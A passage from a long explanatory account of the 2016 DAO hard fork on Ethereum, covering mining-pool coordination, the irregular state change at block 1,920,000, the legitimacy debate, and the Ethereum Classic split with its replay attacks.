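Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player does best by choosing what the others choose. A simple example, with invented numbers, has two mining pools of equal size. Each pool earns 10 a day if both mine the same chain, but only 2 if they split, because few people want to buy the ether of a chain that half the miners have left. Being on the chain its members prefer is worth an additional 2 a day to each pool. Pool A's members prefer the old chain, and pool B's prefer the fork.

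| | Pool B mines the fork | Pool B mines the old chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Pool A mines the fork** | A gets 10, B gets 12 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| **Pool A mines the old chain** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 12, B gets 10 |

If both pools are on the fork, A's payoff would drop from 10 to 4 if it left alone, so it stays even though its members dislike the fork. If both are on the old chain, B's payoff would drop from 10 to 4 if it left, so it stays too. Both outcomes are stable (Nash equilibria), and the table doesn't determine which one will occur, because that depends on what each pool expects the other to do.

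Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will mine the fork. A can expect 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p from mining the fork and 4p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 8p from mining the old chain. The fork is the better choice when p is above 0.625. Without the members' preference, the threshold would be 0.5. But at p = 0.9, A can expect 9.2 from the fork and only 4.8 from the old chain. Ethpool was in roughly this position after the other large pools had announced their plans.

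By the same arithmetic, if A's members valued the old chain at 8 or more instead of 2, the tipping point would rise to 1, and A would mine the old chain whatever it expected B to do. A few miners seem to have felt that strongly. Bitcoin Magazine reported that about 0.5% of the network's mining power had joined a pool for the old chain before the fork. Sirer also expected some people to mine the old chain at a loss because they wanted Ethereum to fail. He advised everyone else to ignore them until their money ran out, but the old chain lasted longer than he expected.

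*A Survey on Applications of Game Theory in Blockchain* (2019) describes a fuller model, in which both users and miners choose between two chains, and a miner's income depends partly on how the users divide. This is closer to 2016, when exchanges mattered as much as other pools. *Blockchain Governance* (2020) applies its own payoff formulas to the DAO fork. It starts from the yes votes of pools with 54% of the mining power and predicts that the community will move to the upgraded chain, where the payoffs are higher. It takes Ethereum's later success relative to Ethereum Classic as confirmation. But this is a weak test of the formulas, because it is a single case whose result was already known, and a chain's later value may be as much an effect of the majority's choice as a reason for it.

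A year and a half later, Buterin himself explained the decision more in terms of signals than payoffs. He compared a community deciding on a fork to an army about to charge. A soldier who runs forward alone will die, so the general's order is useful mainly because each soldier knows that the others have heard it too. Buterin calls such signals flags, and his simplest blockchain example is a signal that a hard fork "is happening". In July 2016 the carbonvote, the default in Geth, the pools' announcements and the exchanges' plans all indicated that the fork would go ahead. None of them forced anyone to join, but each gave people more reason to expect that others would.

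This account fits the events well, but expectations alone may not have decided the outcome. Many people wanted the fork for its own sake, including holders who would get their money back. Ethpool is the clearest case because its vote favored one chain while expected income favored the other. With other pools, an observer cannot separate the two motives. Immediately after the fork, *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) put the share of miners on the new chain at roughly 85%. That was far above the 54% whose pools had declared support, though some of the added miners may have already favored the fork but not voted.

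### Block 1,920,000

The hard fork made a short edit to account balances, which the developers wrote into the client software. Detrio (2017) calls it an "irregular state change" in *EIP-779*, one of the numbered documents that describe changes to Ethereum. Other hard forks alter the rules by which Ethereum runs programs or builds blocks, but this one left those rules unchanged.

The developers first made a list of accounts as of block 1,880,000, around 14 July. It has 116 entries: The DAO, 57 child DAOs, and an extraBalance account for each of these 58 contracts. The extraBalance accounts held the surplus that late buyers had paid in a token sale. Freezing the list six days before the fork gave people time to check it. Freezing it early was also fairly safe, because the attacker could not have completed a new split in time to move the stolen ether into an unlisted contract.

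Before running any of the transactions in block 1,920,000, each updated client moved the whole balance of every account on the list to a single new contract, WithdrawDAO. No owner signed the transfer, nobody paid gas for it, and no transaction on the ledger records it. In the terms of Buterin's white paper, the clients edited the state S directly for that one step instead of using the rule APPLY. Anyone who replays Ethereum's ledger from the beginning needs a client that contains the list, or the balances will be wrong from this block onward. The Ethereum Foundation's current specification of the system still includes the transfer, in *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*.

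Block 1,920,000 arrived on 20 July, almost two hours earlier than the public countdowns had predicted, and BW.com, a Chinese mining pool, mined the first block on the new chain. Blocks 1,920,000 to 1,920,009 also had to contain the text "dao-hard-fork" in a field that miners can normally fill as they like. Clients set to follow the fork rejected any of these ten blocks that lacked the text, and clients set to stay on the old chain rejected any that had it. The different balances would have separated the two groups anyway, but a client would have had to execute a block to detect the difference. The marker let it distinguish the two chains by reading only the block's header, the short summary at the top.

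Buterin reported that about 12 million ether had moved and that Geth (Go), Parity (Rust) and the Java client had all followed the new chain. Most of this ether came from the child DAOs of the Robin Hood group's rescuers. The fork emptied those along with the thief's, which ended the chase between the two sides.

### How holders got their ether back

WithdrawDAO paid one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. When a holder called its "withdraw" function, it did the following:

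1. It asked The DAO how many tokens she had.
2. It told The DAO to transfer those tokens from her to WithdrawDAO, which she had to authorize beforehand.
3. It sent her the matching amount of ether.

If the transfer or the payment failed, the contract undid everything. It also took the tokens before it paid, whereas splitDAO paid first.

A second function sent any surplus to a group of trustees. It added WithdrawDAO's remaining ether to the value of the tokens it had collected, then subtracted the value of all DAO tokens. Suppose the contract starts with 120 ether and the tokens are worth 110. After holders redeem tokens worth 40, it has 80 ether and 40 in tokens, and 80 + 40 − 110 leaves a surplus of 10. Anyone could call the function, but the money could go only to the trustees' address. The trustees were to pay people who had bought late at a higher price, and to settle cases that the split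 procedure and the attack had complicated. The team deliberately divided the work this way as a trade-off between auditability and completeness, according to *Ethereum Hard Fork Specification*, a repost of Slock.it's text. A short rule that anyone could check covered nearly everyone, and the trustees would handle the exceptions.

Sirer supported the fork because he thought The DAO's contract had faults at many levels, but he disliked that the new refund contract relied on that contract's record of who owned what. Anyone who found a way to create false tokens could have exchanged them for real ether, with about $115 million at stake. Sirer would have recorded everyone's balance at a fixed block and paid refunds from that list. The team preferred its own design because it was simple, let people keep trading their tokens, and needed no trusted person to compile the list. Sirer did not press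 the point. He knew of no way to create false tokens, and Buterin sent him an outline of a proof that the token code could not be abused in that way.

Refunds began at once. CoinDesk counted 11.58 million ether in the contract shortly after the fork and about 6.6 million six hours later, so about 43% had left in 1,188 transactions. If each transaction went to a different person, only about 5% of The DAO's estimated 23,574 investors had been repaid by then. The money went out so fast because the 500 largest addresses had held more than 70% of the tokens. Buterin counted about 4.5 million ether that had gone to token holders and 463,000 to the trustees.

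### Emptied, but neither reversed nor switched off

The fork reversed no transactions, and most of the roughly 12 million ether it moved was held by the rescuers, not the hackers. Fortune (2016) got both points wrong when it called the fork "a full rollback of the malicious DAO transactions" that took the ether from the hackers' accounts. That description has been common ever since, including in academic work, where Liu and colleagues write that the fork reversed the affected transactions.

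The hard fork kept every block since the attack on 17 June, including those that record the theft, and added a correction at the end. A rollback would have discarded all of those blocks, some 200,000 at about 14 seconds per block, and undone everyone's payments from those five weeks along with the theft. The correction worked much as a bank leaves a fraudulent payment on a customer's statement and credits the account with the same sum. But a bank's contract with the customer authorises such corrections, whereas Ethereum's rules had no provision for them.

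Opponents of the fork make the same technical point. Ethereum Classic accepts that it was "technically not a 'rollback'" but considers it worse, because people intervened in one particular contract and overruled it. *Genesis* overstates the change when it describes the fork as having rewritten The DAO's contract. The fork left the code at The DAO's address unchanged, including the bug, and altered only the amount of ether at that address and at the 115 others.

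The fork therefore took The DAO's funds away, which is one of the four ways to stop a contract. The abandoned soft fork would have frozen them, and nobody halted the code or blocked people from calling it. For an investment fund, losing its money has nearly the same effect as having its code halted, since it cannot invest without money. The difference matters more for a program that can do harm without a balance or can earn a new one. The DAO's functions still ran after the fork, and the refunds depended on them because WithdrawDAO had to call The DAO to collect a holder's tokens each time she claimed her ether.

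## The dispute over whether the fork was legitimate

Ethereum's users had shown that they could override a contract, but people still disagree about whether they had any right to. Much of the argument is about the phrase "code is law". The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made it famous in his writing about the early internet, where software and hardware limit what people can do much as statutes do elsewhere. For example, a web shop's software decides whether a customer can return a pair of shoes. Myers points out in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that Lessig was describing how the internet worked, and that some Ethereum users turned his description into a principle. As a principle, the phrase means that nobody should overrule the software, even if the programmer made a mistake.

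### The case for the fork

People bought DAO tokens to fund projects and share in the profits, on the understanding that they could leave with their share of the ether, not that one holder could collect the same share repeatedly. What the code did, in Myers's words, "was absolutely not the behaviour that was intended by its human authors". If the wording of an ordinary contract differs from what the parties meant, a judge can interpret it according to their intentions, and can refuse to enforce it if there was fraud. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024) explain in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* that a smart contract leaves no room for this step, because it executes its code whatever anyone meant. On this view, the fork did what a court could have done with an ordinary contract and put the parties' intentions ahead of the wording, though it did so late and by unusual means.

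Supporters of the fork also feared that Ethereum might not recover from a theft on this scale, a worry that Finyear's *Consequences of an Ethereum Fork* describes as growing. Much of The DAO's ether probably came from Ethereum's most committed users, and heavy losses might have driven them and their projects away. After Ethereum's planned switch from miners to validators, the thief could also have deposited the stolen ether to gain influence over the ledger.

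Ethereum Classic's history, *Genesis*, dismisses that last fear as a myth that the designers of the new system denied at the time. The thief had less than 5% of all ether, and in a design such as Tendermint a group needs more than a third of the voting power to block transactions. But only deposited ether would count, so the thief's 3.6 million would have been enough if everyone else had deposited less than 7.2 million. The danger was conceivable but remote, and Ethereum did not switch to the new system until 2022.

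Some supporters wanted to act much faster than the developers did. Three days after the attack, the computer scientist Dominic Williams started a petition calling for a soft fork on 23 June and a hard fork on 27 June. Williams (2016) claimed in *Hard fork Ethereum to revert the hack of The DAO* that there was "widespread support for a hard fork among Ethereum figures". But support among well-known figures did not show what other users wanted, and some of those figures had money in The DAO.

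A third argument was that nobody could impose the fork. According to IBTimes UK's *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*, Buterin welcomed the flaw that defeated the soft fork, because it kept a small group of miners from changing Ethereum on their own. A hard fork needed the agreement of the wider community. Sirer, writing on Hacking Distributed, assumed that the community had settled the policy through discussion. Cryptonewz (2016) reported that, on the day of the fork, he criticized what he called "long-chain fetishism", the belief that a currency gets its value from the length of its blockchain.

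An article in Vice defended intervention more generally, arguing that every blockchain relies on developers and miners whom its users have to trust, and that they must be able to step in when the technology fails. Its example of a failure was a flaw in the blockchain's own code or design. But Ethereum's code had worked correctly in June, and only The DAO's contract was faulty. The argument therefore supports the fork only if a contract with 15% of all ether counts as part of the system that developers have to keep working.

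### The case against it

The DAO's terms addressed the argument about intentions by stating that "The DAO’s code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation", and that any description in ordinary language was only for educational purposes. If the two conflicted, the code prevailed. The terms also warned buyers that they could lose their money in an unforeseen attack. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker but of disputed authenticity, cited these terms to claim that the ether had been lawfully acquired.

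But the terms were an agreement among people who bought DAO tokens. Miners and node operators had never promised the attacker, or anyone else, to keep using a particular version of Geth. Myers adds that Geth is code too. If whatever the code does is right, a new version of Geth that moves the ether is also right. To rule out the fork, opponents needed a further promise, that Ethereum's developers and users would leave contracts alone.

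Opponents of the fork had good grounds for saying that Ethereum had promised not to interfere with contracts. Its website had advertised applications that would run without interference. Charles Hoskinson, one of Ethereum's founders, recalls on the blog of his company IOG that Gavin Wood, another founder, invented new words to express the idea that code is law. He also writes that Buterin appeared in the media almost every week to explain why the world needed contracts that resist censorship. Many people who never invested in The DAO bought ether or wrote contracts because of this promise. The fork weakened the promise to them in order to repay The DAO's investors, so opponents called it a bailout and compared it to the 2008 bank rescue.

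An Ethereum Classic supporter writing as Arvicco made the fullest argument about precedent in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* (2016). Arvicco asked whether a community that starts to judge contracts would also shut down a pyramid scheme, and whether it would tolerate a black market that sells marijuana and fake identity cards but close it when it begins to sell cocaine. Arvicco also asked who would be the police, the judge and the jury, and how anyone could appeal. Arvicco thought it even worse to make an exception "just this one time", because a victim's chances would then depend on whom they know. Courts might also cite the fork as a precedent and order Ethereum's developers to reverse other transactions.

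The predicted flood of further exceptions did not follow. Ethereum's users later refused to rescue the owners of frozen Parity wallets, and *Genesis* describes the DAO fork as the only one of its kind so far. But this record supports Arvicco's complaint about favoritism, because two groups lost money through faulty contracts, only one got it back, and no rule that existed beforehand explains the difference.

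The worry about precedent rests on the idea that a ledger used all over the world should be neutral. In its declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic (2016) asked "who is to say what is right and wrong?" among people with different laws and customs. It also complained that the fork had damaged fungibility, the property that makes one unit of a currency as good as any other. The attacker's ether was no longer as good as other people's, because a majority disapproved of how the attacker had got it. Supporters of the old ledger still make their case in moral terms. Burns (2025), in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, calls "code is law" a "moral commitment to the permanence of truth".

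Arvicco, who opposed the fork, compared the finality of transactions on the ledger to gravity. A piano pushed out of a window will fall, but killing a passer-by with it is still illegal. Likewise, a transaction is final, but the courts can still deal with a thief. The comparison shows how someone could oppose the fork without defending theft, but it doesn't describe Ethereum, because a transaction, unlike gravity, can be overridden if enough people agree. Arvicco's own complaint was that the Ethereum Foundation "broke the 'law'". Because people can break this law, its defenders need to explain why it should be kept.

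The courts would also have offered investors an uncertain remedy. As De Filippi and colleagues note, a victim usually cannot find out who controls a blockchain address, and bailiffs cannot seize ether from a contract unless its code allows it. *Genesis* argues that investigators would have identified the attacker sooner if the fork had not removed the pressure to do so. In the meantime, the Robin Hood group could have kept pursuing the attacker through the child DAOs. The group had already secured 70% of the ether, so *Genesis* puts the worst outcome for investors at a temporary loss of 30%.

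If that is right, the fork was unnecessary as well as wrong. But the chase could have continued indefinitely. The rescuers could have automated much of it, but one missed deadline would have let the attacker withdraw the money. A supporter of the fork could reasonably prefer a single correction to a contest between two groups exploiting the same bug.

### Objections to the procedure

A person can think investors deserved their money back and still object to how the decision was made. Kathleen Breitman wrote in Bitcoin Magazine's *Why Ethereum’s Hard Fork Will Cause Problems in the Coming Year* that Ethereum had no official forum for such a dispute and no official way to vote, so people made decisions "on the fly". Her description is accurate, though she was an executive of Tezos, a rival blockchain with a built-in voting system, and had a commercial reason to say so.

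Her first complaint was about the short notice. The Foundation announced the vote in a blog post, and news of it spread only through Twitter and Reddit in the few hours before voting closed. Wilcke explained that time limits required "swift adoption" of the fork. That was a good reason to fork in July, but it didn't justify holding the vote in less than a day, because Geth's developers had given up on the soft fork at the end of June and the Foundation could have set a date for the vote some two weeks earlier. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd thought a split would harm Bitcoin more than Ethereum, because shops and customers used Bitcoin without following the news about it. If he was right, Ethereum's small role in commerce limited the damage from the poor notice, though it did not make the notice adequate.

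How much the low turnout matters depends on what the vote was for. The votes represented only about one ether in eighteen. That might be enough to choose a default that anyone could change, and supporters could say that people who did not vote were content to leave the choice to others. But the Foundation later used the result for more than choosing a default. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Buterin had earlier described carbonvote as a way to see "which way the wind is blowing". Ten days after the count, in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) listed the result among the signs of a community consensus and announced that the Foundation would concentrate its resources on the new chain. He also cited the applications and services that had moved there, which were better evidence of adoption, but they had moved after the vote and partly because of it.

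Opponents also objected to counting ether instead of people. *Genesis* gives the example of one holder with 90,000 ether outvoting 10,000 community members with 8 ether each, by 90,000 votes to 80,000. The usual reply is that nobody could have counted people, because one person can open a thousand addresses and nobody checks who is behind them. Opening more addresses does not create more ether, so a vote weighted by ether is much harder to rig in this way. The vote still gave the most say to those with the most money and left out developers and node operators who held little ether.

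Critics of Geth's default objected that it counted inaction as support for the fork, and its defenders replied that the opposite default would have made a split more likely. Either default would have put some people on a chain they had not chosen. Mist avoided this problem by prompting every user to choose, and Geth could have avoided it by not starting until the operator chose a chain. The drawback is that any node that updated itself while its operator was away would have stopped working until the operator returned.

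The conflicts of interest are harder to excuse. According to *Genesis*, all eleven curators had worked for the Ethereum project or the Foundation. The Foundation's former communications chief was one of the leaders of Slock.it, which wrote the specification for the fork. Several members of the Foundation owned DAO tokens. *Fortune* reported that opponents accused influential people of lobbying for a change that would return their own money. Someone at Slock.it publicly asked for the names of people organizing resistance to the fork.

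Breitman saw no sign that the Foundation had acted in bad faith, and *Genesis* attributes the decisions to honest disagreement, adding that every blockchain project gives its builders a financial stake. In 2016 the people who understood Ethereum well enough to repair the damage were also the most likely to have invested in its biggest project, so excluding them might have left nobody to write the software. But they could have disclosed how many tokens they held and left the timing and form of the vote to people who held none. Breitman was mainly worried that Ethereum depended on the good faith of a few people, which outsiders had no way to check.

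### Does freedom to leave amount to consent?

Supporters answered all these objections by saying that nobody had to accept the fork. Buterin pointed out that everyone who owned ether before block 1,920,000 now owned the same amount on both ledgers, and he wrote that the Foundation had never opposed other people using its code to run separate blockchains. Unlike a citizen who loses a vote and has to obey the result or emigrate, an Ethereum user could ignore the result or use both ledgers.

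In *Now the Code Runs Itself*, Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018) discuss the dispute using two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Members who are unhappy with an organization can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). When leaving is easy, they have less need of a voice. Reijers and colleagues think leaving was easy in 2016 but warn against relying on that. They argue that if a future fork destroyed the wealth of everyone who opposed it, it would be hard to call the choice to stay or leave voluntary.

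Even in 2016, how much a person lost by staying on the old ledger depended on what they used Ethereum for. Someone who only held ether gave up nothing, because they could keep it on both ledgers. A programmer who ran a hedging contract also had a copy on each ledger and was free to stay on the old one, but her copy there would be useless if her customers, the exchanges and the supplier of the dollar price all moved to the new ledger.

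Following the majority onto the new chain is weak evidence of consent to the fork. Ethpool's operators adopted the fork after their members had voted against it, because they expected the old chain to die. Someone who joins the majority for that reason is acting on what they expect others to do, so their choice shows little about whether they think the fork was right.

The people who organized the fork also made leaving riskier than necessary. Ethereum Classic's declaration complained that they had deliberately left out replay protection, a safeguard that stops a transaction signed for one ledger from being copied onto the other. *Genesis* suggests they left it out because preparing for a split would have meant admitting that one might happen, which could have made it more likely. The exchange Poloniex said the Foundation's representatives had repeatedly given assurances that the community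 had little or no interest in the old chain. Anyone who defends a decision by saying that dissenters could leave should at least help them leave safely.

Still, the freedom to leave gave dissenters some protection. The fork did not change the old ledger, where the attacker's ether stayed in the attacker's child DAO. The majority could decide which ledger its own software accepted, but it could not take anything from people who kept using the other version.

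### An emergency in a system meant to run itself

Reijers and colleagues also interpret the fork through a dispute between two early twentieth-century legal theorists, Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt. Kelsen wanted a legal order in which nobody is subject to another person's will. He held that a law is valid if it was made through the proper procedure, whether or not it is just. Each rule gets its validity from a higher one. A parking fine, for example, is valid because of a town regulation, the regulation because of a statute, and the statute because of the constitution. The constitution's validity rests on what Kelsen called the *basic norm*, the assumption that people ought to do as the constitution prescribes. No law in the system can establish this assumption, so people have to supply it themselves.

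Similarly, a blockchain client checks whether a transaction has a valid signature and whether the sender has enough money, but not whether the recipient deserves it. The corresponding basic norm is that one ought to follow the protocol, the set of rules in the client software.

Schmitt objected that Kelsen had tried to build a machine that "now runs by itself". He argued that rules apply only in normal conditions, and that in an emergency somebody has to decide that conditions are no longer normal and set the rules aside. He called this suspension of the legal order the *state of exception* and defined the *sovereign* as whoever decides on it. Schmitt later embraced Nazism, and Reijers and colleagues use his criticism without endorsing his politics. The danger he described was real in Germany, where the president used the emergency article of the Weimar constitution to dissolve parliament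 and opened the way to dictatorship.

Reijers and colleagues find four likenesses between a state of exception and the summer of 2016:

- One person's act had upset the normal order, much as a financial crisis does.
- The existing rules offered no way to undo it.
- Somebody had to declare an emergency, and developers did so when they worked out in a private channel how to get the main exchanges to stop trading.
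- The hard fork then put a new order in place.

Reijers and colleagues conclude that the core developers and the Ethereum Foundation were sovereign before the fork, and that the emergency only revealed this. This group discussed the options in private, wrote the software, and chose the block at which to count the votes. Operators who installed the update were approving a decision that others had made. The paper compares them to the citizens of ancient Rome, who backed the Senate's declaration of an emergency by acting on it.

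They also mention that Ethereum had no rules for emergencies, whereas many constitutions specify who may declare one, what powers follow and how long it lasts. Ethereum also had no public offices, such as a president or a judge.

The analogy is also weak because Schmitt's sovereign can compel people to obey, while roughly 15% of Ethereum's miners did not follow the fork and nobody could punish them. De Filippi and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2018 article, took a different position in a 2024 article. They maintain that nobody, including the core developers, has a claim to sovereign authority over a blockchain. Neither claim perfectly fits the events of 2016. The developers decided which options the public could consider and how it could respond, but miners, exchanges and node operators could have rejected the option they were offered.

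Ethereum was also probably never a machine that ran itself in Kelsen's sense. Its protocol contained no procedure for amending itself, and people had always changed it by installing new software, most recently in a planned upgrade in March 2016. Tezos is closer to Kelsen's idea, because its protocol lets participants vote to change the rules, including the voting procedure itself. In July the developers changed Ethereum in the usual way, but for an extraordinary purpose. They went against a widespread belief about what hard forks were for, but they did not suspend any written rule about who could make one. The fork also did little to create a new order, since the rules for later blocks stayed the same.

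Kelsen's theory can explain the split at least as well as Schmitt's. Until June 2016, users could agree that one ought to follow the protocol, even though some meant the protocol as it stood and others meant the protocol as the community might revise it. Both groups ran the same software and accepted the same blocks, so the difference had no effect until the fork forced them to choose. Schmitt's question about who decides in an emergency remains useful, because Ethereum's rules did not specify who would decide and users found out only from the events.

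### The ability to override and the right to do so

De Filippi and colleagues distinguish the rule of law from *rule by law*, in which a ruler controls others through laws that do not bind the ruler. They apply the same distinction to software. The owner of a social network rules *by* code, because she can banish a user by changing a few settings. A blockchain has a *rule of code*, because its technical rules bind everyone who uses it, including the people who wrote them.

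Lawyers disagree about how much the rule of law requires. On a thin conception, laws must be public, clear and stable, must apply equally to everyone, and must not be retroactive. The rule of code can meet most of these conditions. Thicker conceptions also require the law to protect certain rights, such as property rights. De Filippi and colleagues conclude that the DAO attack was valid under the rule of code but lacked the legitimacy that a thicker conception requires.

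The fork only partly meets the same test. It restored property to people who had lost it, which a thick conception would favor. But it did so through a measure that applied to 116 listed accounts and to past events, which the thin conception forbids. Courts reconcile these two demands by deciding individual cases under existing general rules. Ethereum had nobody to act as a court and no general rule about stolen ether.

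People can override a contract if enough of them run the new software, but a right to override it would require reasons that the losing side could recognize as fair, even while disagreeing with the result. In July 2016, the Foundation could have improved the process by announcing the vote two weeks ahead, asking developers to disclose their DAO tokens, and including replay protection. DAO balances were public, so it could also have reported how many votes came from addresses that held DAO tokens. That count would have missed investors who kept their tokens at other addresses, but it would have given some idea of how far self-interest explained the result.

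Other improvements would have had to be in place before the attack. Breitman wanted everyone to know in advance how the community would settle a dispute, preferably by a vote on the blockchain. Such a vote would be binding and well publicized, but it would still favor the rich. Reijers and colleagues suggest studying the political scientist Clinton Rossiter's idea of a *constitutional dictatorship*, the use of emergency powers in ways that preserve democracy and civil rights. For a blockchain, this could mean a written standard for when the community may intervene, a time limit, a way to appeal, and a decision by people who have nothing to gain from it.

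Rules of this kind would have met most of Breitman's objections, which concerned how the Foundation reached its decision, but they would not have satisfied Arvicco, who thought a blockchain community should not judge contracts at all. In his view, a fair and well-known procedure might even be worse than the improvised one of 2016, because people would find it easier to use again.

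## The split: Ethereum Classic and the ledger that kept running

Few people expected the old ledger to outlive the hard fork of 20 July 2016. The usual theory, according to *A Short History of Replay Protection*, was that a majority of the computing power would crush any minority chain. Supporters of the fork were counting on users to move quickly to the new chain and leave the attacker with worthless coins on the old one, as CoinDesk's *The DAO Hacker is Getting Away* explained that August. Instead, the old ledger has run for more than ten years as Ethereum Classic, and its currency, ETC, trades separately from Ethereum's ether, ETH.

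### Three days with almost no miners

At first the theory looked right. Kiffer, Levin and Mislove (2017), in *Stick a fork in it*, ran full nodes on both networks, exported every block and transaction to a database, and compared the two chains over nine months. They found that Ethereum Classic lost roughly 90% of its nodes at once and produced hardly any blocks for almost a day.

The software sets a difficulty, which determines how many attempts, or hashes, miners need on average to find a block. If blocks arrive more slowly than one every 14 seconds, the software lowers the difficulty, but only by a limited amount per block. With a limit of 5%, for example, it would take about 45 blocks to cut the difficulty by nine tenths, and the first of those blocks would be very slow. On Ethereum Classic, the average gap between blocks rose above 1,200 seconds and took almost two days to return to normal.

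A gap that long suggests that more than 90% of miners had left the old chain. At the old difficulty, a tenth of the miners would have found a block about every 140 seconds. A gap of 1,200 seconds corresponds to little more than 1% of the former computing power. Buterin had counted about 85% of miners on the new chain, so most of the other 15% were apparently not mining the old one either.

One miner who stayed was Wiz, a self-described crypto-anarchist whose messages appear in Torpey's *The Night Poloniex Listed Ethereum Classic*. Wiz soon had 20% of the old chain's computing power, and a day later 40%. When the only other major pool went down, Wiz mined alone for about ten minutes, adding some 31 blocks in a row, and could have kept any transaction off the ledger during that time.

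No centralized exchange traded the coins, so Wiz could sell them only on Bitsquare, a small peer-to-peer market, or in a forum thread. The old chain's computing power kept falling, and Wiz thought about going back to the new chain. Less than two hours later, Poloniex listed ETC. BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”* (2017) dates the listing to 23 July. Within hours Wiz's coins were worth more than $20,000, and they peaked at about $90,000.

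Around the time of the listing, Wiz estimated the whole network's power at about 30 gigahashes (billion attempts) per second. A day later it was about 500, according to Arvicco's *ETC exchange trading and other news* (2016). CoinDesk's *Ethereum's Two Ethereums Explained* reported that it had reached 544 by 28 July, or 13% of Ethereum's power. The project had four developers at the time.

### Why the miners came back

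Kiffer and colleagues calculated how many hashes a miner needed on each chain to earn one dollar. A block paid 5 ether, so they divided the difficulty by 5 to get the hashes per ether, then by the price in dollars. Suppose Ethereum's difficulty is 60 trillion and its ether costs $12. A miner needs 12 trillion hashes for one ether, or 1 trillion for a dollar. If Ethereum Classic's difficulty is 6 trillion and ETC costs $1.20, a dollar also takes 1 trillion hashes, so a miner who cares only about money has no reason to prefer the bigger chain.

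The real figures for the two chains were almost identical throughout the nine months. When the price of one chain's coin rose, miners could move to that chain until its rising difficulty cancelled the advantage. In the two weeks after the fork, Kiffer and colleagues saw Ethereum's difficulty fall as Ethereum Classic's rose, which suggests that some miners switched back. They could not confirm this because a block usually identifies only the pool that mined it.

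The buyers probably came before the miners, because the old chain's computing power grew about seventeenfold within about a day of the listing in July. Matching returns alone do not show that order. This sequence supports Sirer's view that exchanges mattered more than mining power. It also explains why coordination among pools did not end the old chain. Ethpool's operators had feared mining coins that nobody would buy, and they no longer had that reason to stay away once there were buyers.

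Exchanges had their own reason to deal with ETC. An exchange that held customers' ether at the time of the fork now also held the same number of ETC, which arguably belonged to those customers. Bitfinex credited its customers with as much ETC as they had held in ether, according to its *Ethereum Classic Launch*.

The majority could still have attacked the old chain. Chandler Guo of BW.com, the pool that had mined the first block on the new chain, talked about doing so. But ForkLog reported that he then changed his mind and planned to use his equipment to support Ethereum Classic.

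### How an exchange could pay twice

The organizers of the fork had left out replay protection, and the consequences became clear within a week. Suppose an exchange kept 1,000 ether at one address before the fork. It now has 1,000 ETH and 1,000 ETC there. A customer asks to withdraw the 10 ETH in her account.

1. The exchange signs a transaction that sends 10 ether to her address. The transaction gives the amount, the recipient, the gas and a serial number, but does not name a ledger.
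2. Ethereum's miners process it, and the exchange has 990 ETH left.
3. The customer copies the signed transaction to Ethereum Classic's network. The signature is valid there too, the address holds enough, and the serial number is the next one due. The exchange now has 990 ETC as well.

The exchange owed her 10 ETH but paid her 10 ETH and 10 ETC. She can deposit the 10 ETH and withdraw it again to get another 10 ETC. Ignoring fees, a hundred withdrawals would take all of the exchange's ETC.

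Customers of the exchange Coinbase did this on 26 July, according to the technology site Motherboard. Peter Vessenes, a former head of the Bitcoin Foundation, thought they had probably drained Coinbase's ETC fairly quickly. The gain per withdrawal was small, since an ETC cost just over $1 and an ETH about $13.

The serial number prevents a recipient from submitting the same payment twice on one ledger, but each ledger keeps its own count. *Navajo Indians Help Explain Ethereum / Classic Replay Attacks* (Seberino, 2016) reports a payment of about 5 ether, with serial number 115,255, that appears in block 1,920,100 on Ethereum and block 1,920,021 on Ethereum Classic.

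Holders could protect themselves by keeping their two balances at different addresses, so that a copied payment would fail for lack of funds. Buterin recommended a "splitter" contract that took two addresses and sent a holder's ether to the first on Ethereum and to the second on Ethereum Classic. He also urged Ethereum Classic's community to change its transaction format.

That October, Buterin (2016) proposed a more lasting remedy for Ethereum itself in *EIP-155*. Under this rule, the sender includes the intended chain's number in the data she signs. Ethereum's number is 1, and Ethereum Classic chose 61. Changing the number invalidates the signature, and a chain with a different number rejects the unaltered transaction. Ethereum adopted the rule from block 2,675,000, in November 2016, and Ethereum Classic added replay protection in January 2017.

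Both signature formats remained valid on Ethereum, so the rule helped only people whose wallets used the new one. Kiffer and colleagues still counted hundreds of copied transactions a day in the spring of 2017, and most had appeared on Ethereum first. Some may have been harmless, because a sender may want a payment to go through on both chains.

### What the attacker kept

The attacker kept the money on Ethereum Classic, because the override applied only to the ledger used by people who accepted it. Anyone who bought or mined ETC helped give the stolen coins value.

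The Robin Hood group could have kept chasing the attacker from one child DAO to the next on the old chain, but BitMEX reports that it decided not to. The attacker moved the coins into another child DAO, waited out its delays, and on 6 September 2016 transferred about 3.6 million ETC to an ordinary account. The coins were worth more than $5 million, according to CoinDesk's *The Stolen DAO Funds Are On the Move*, and made up about 5% of all ETC, according to Morris's *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum’s Epic Fail* (2016). The attacker sent 1,000 ETC to an account associated with Ethereum Classic's developers.

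From then on, the attacker's only obstacle was finding someone to trade with. ShapeShift, a service for swapping cryptocurrencies, had restrictions. CoinDesk's *The Plot Thickens As DAO Attacker Trades Stolen Funds for Bitcoin* describes how the attacker tried to get around them in October by dividing coins into lots of 2,333 ETC, and exchanged nearly $100,000 worth for bitcoin. By December about 300,000 ETC had passed through many different accounts.

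In November 2017 the attacker still held 3,360,332 ETC. The price had risen so much that BitMEX valued them at about $60 million, roughly what the whole theft had been worth on the day it happened. The same number of coins on Ethereum would have been worth about $1.2 billion, so the fork had by then cost the attacker about 95% of the coins' possible value. In August 2016 the loss had been closer to 80%, with $8.5 million in ETC against nearly $40 million in ETH. An override that most people accept can therefore take away most of a thief's gain, but how much depends on the price of the coin on the ledger where the override isn't applied.

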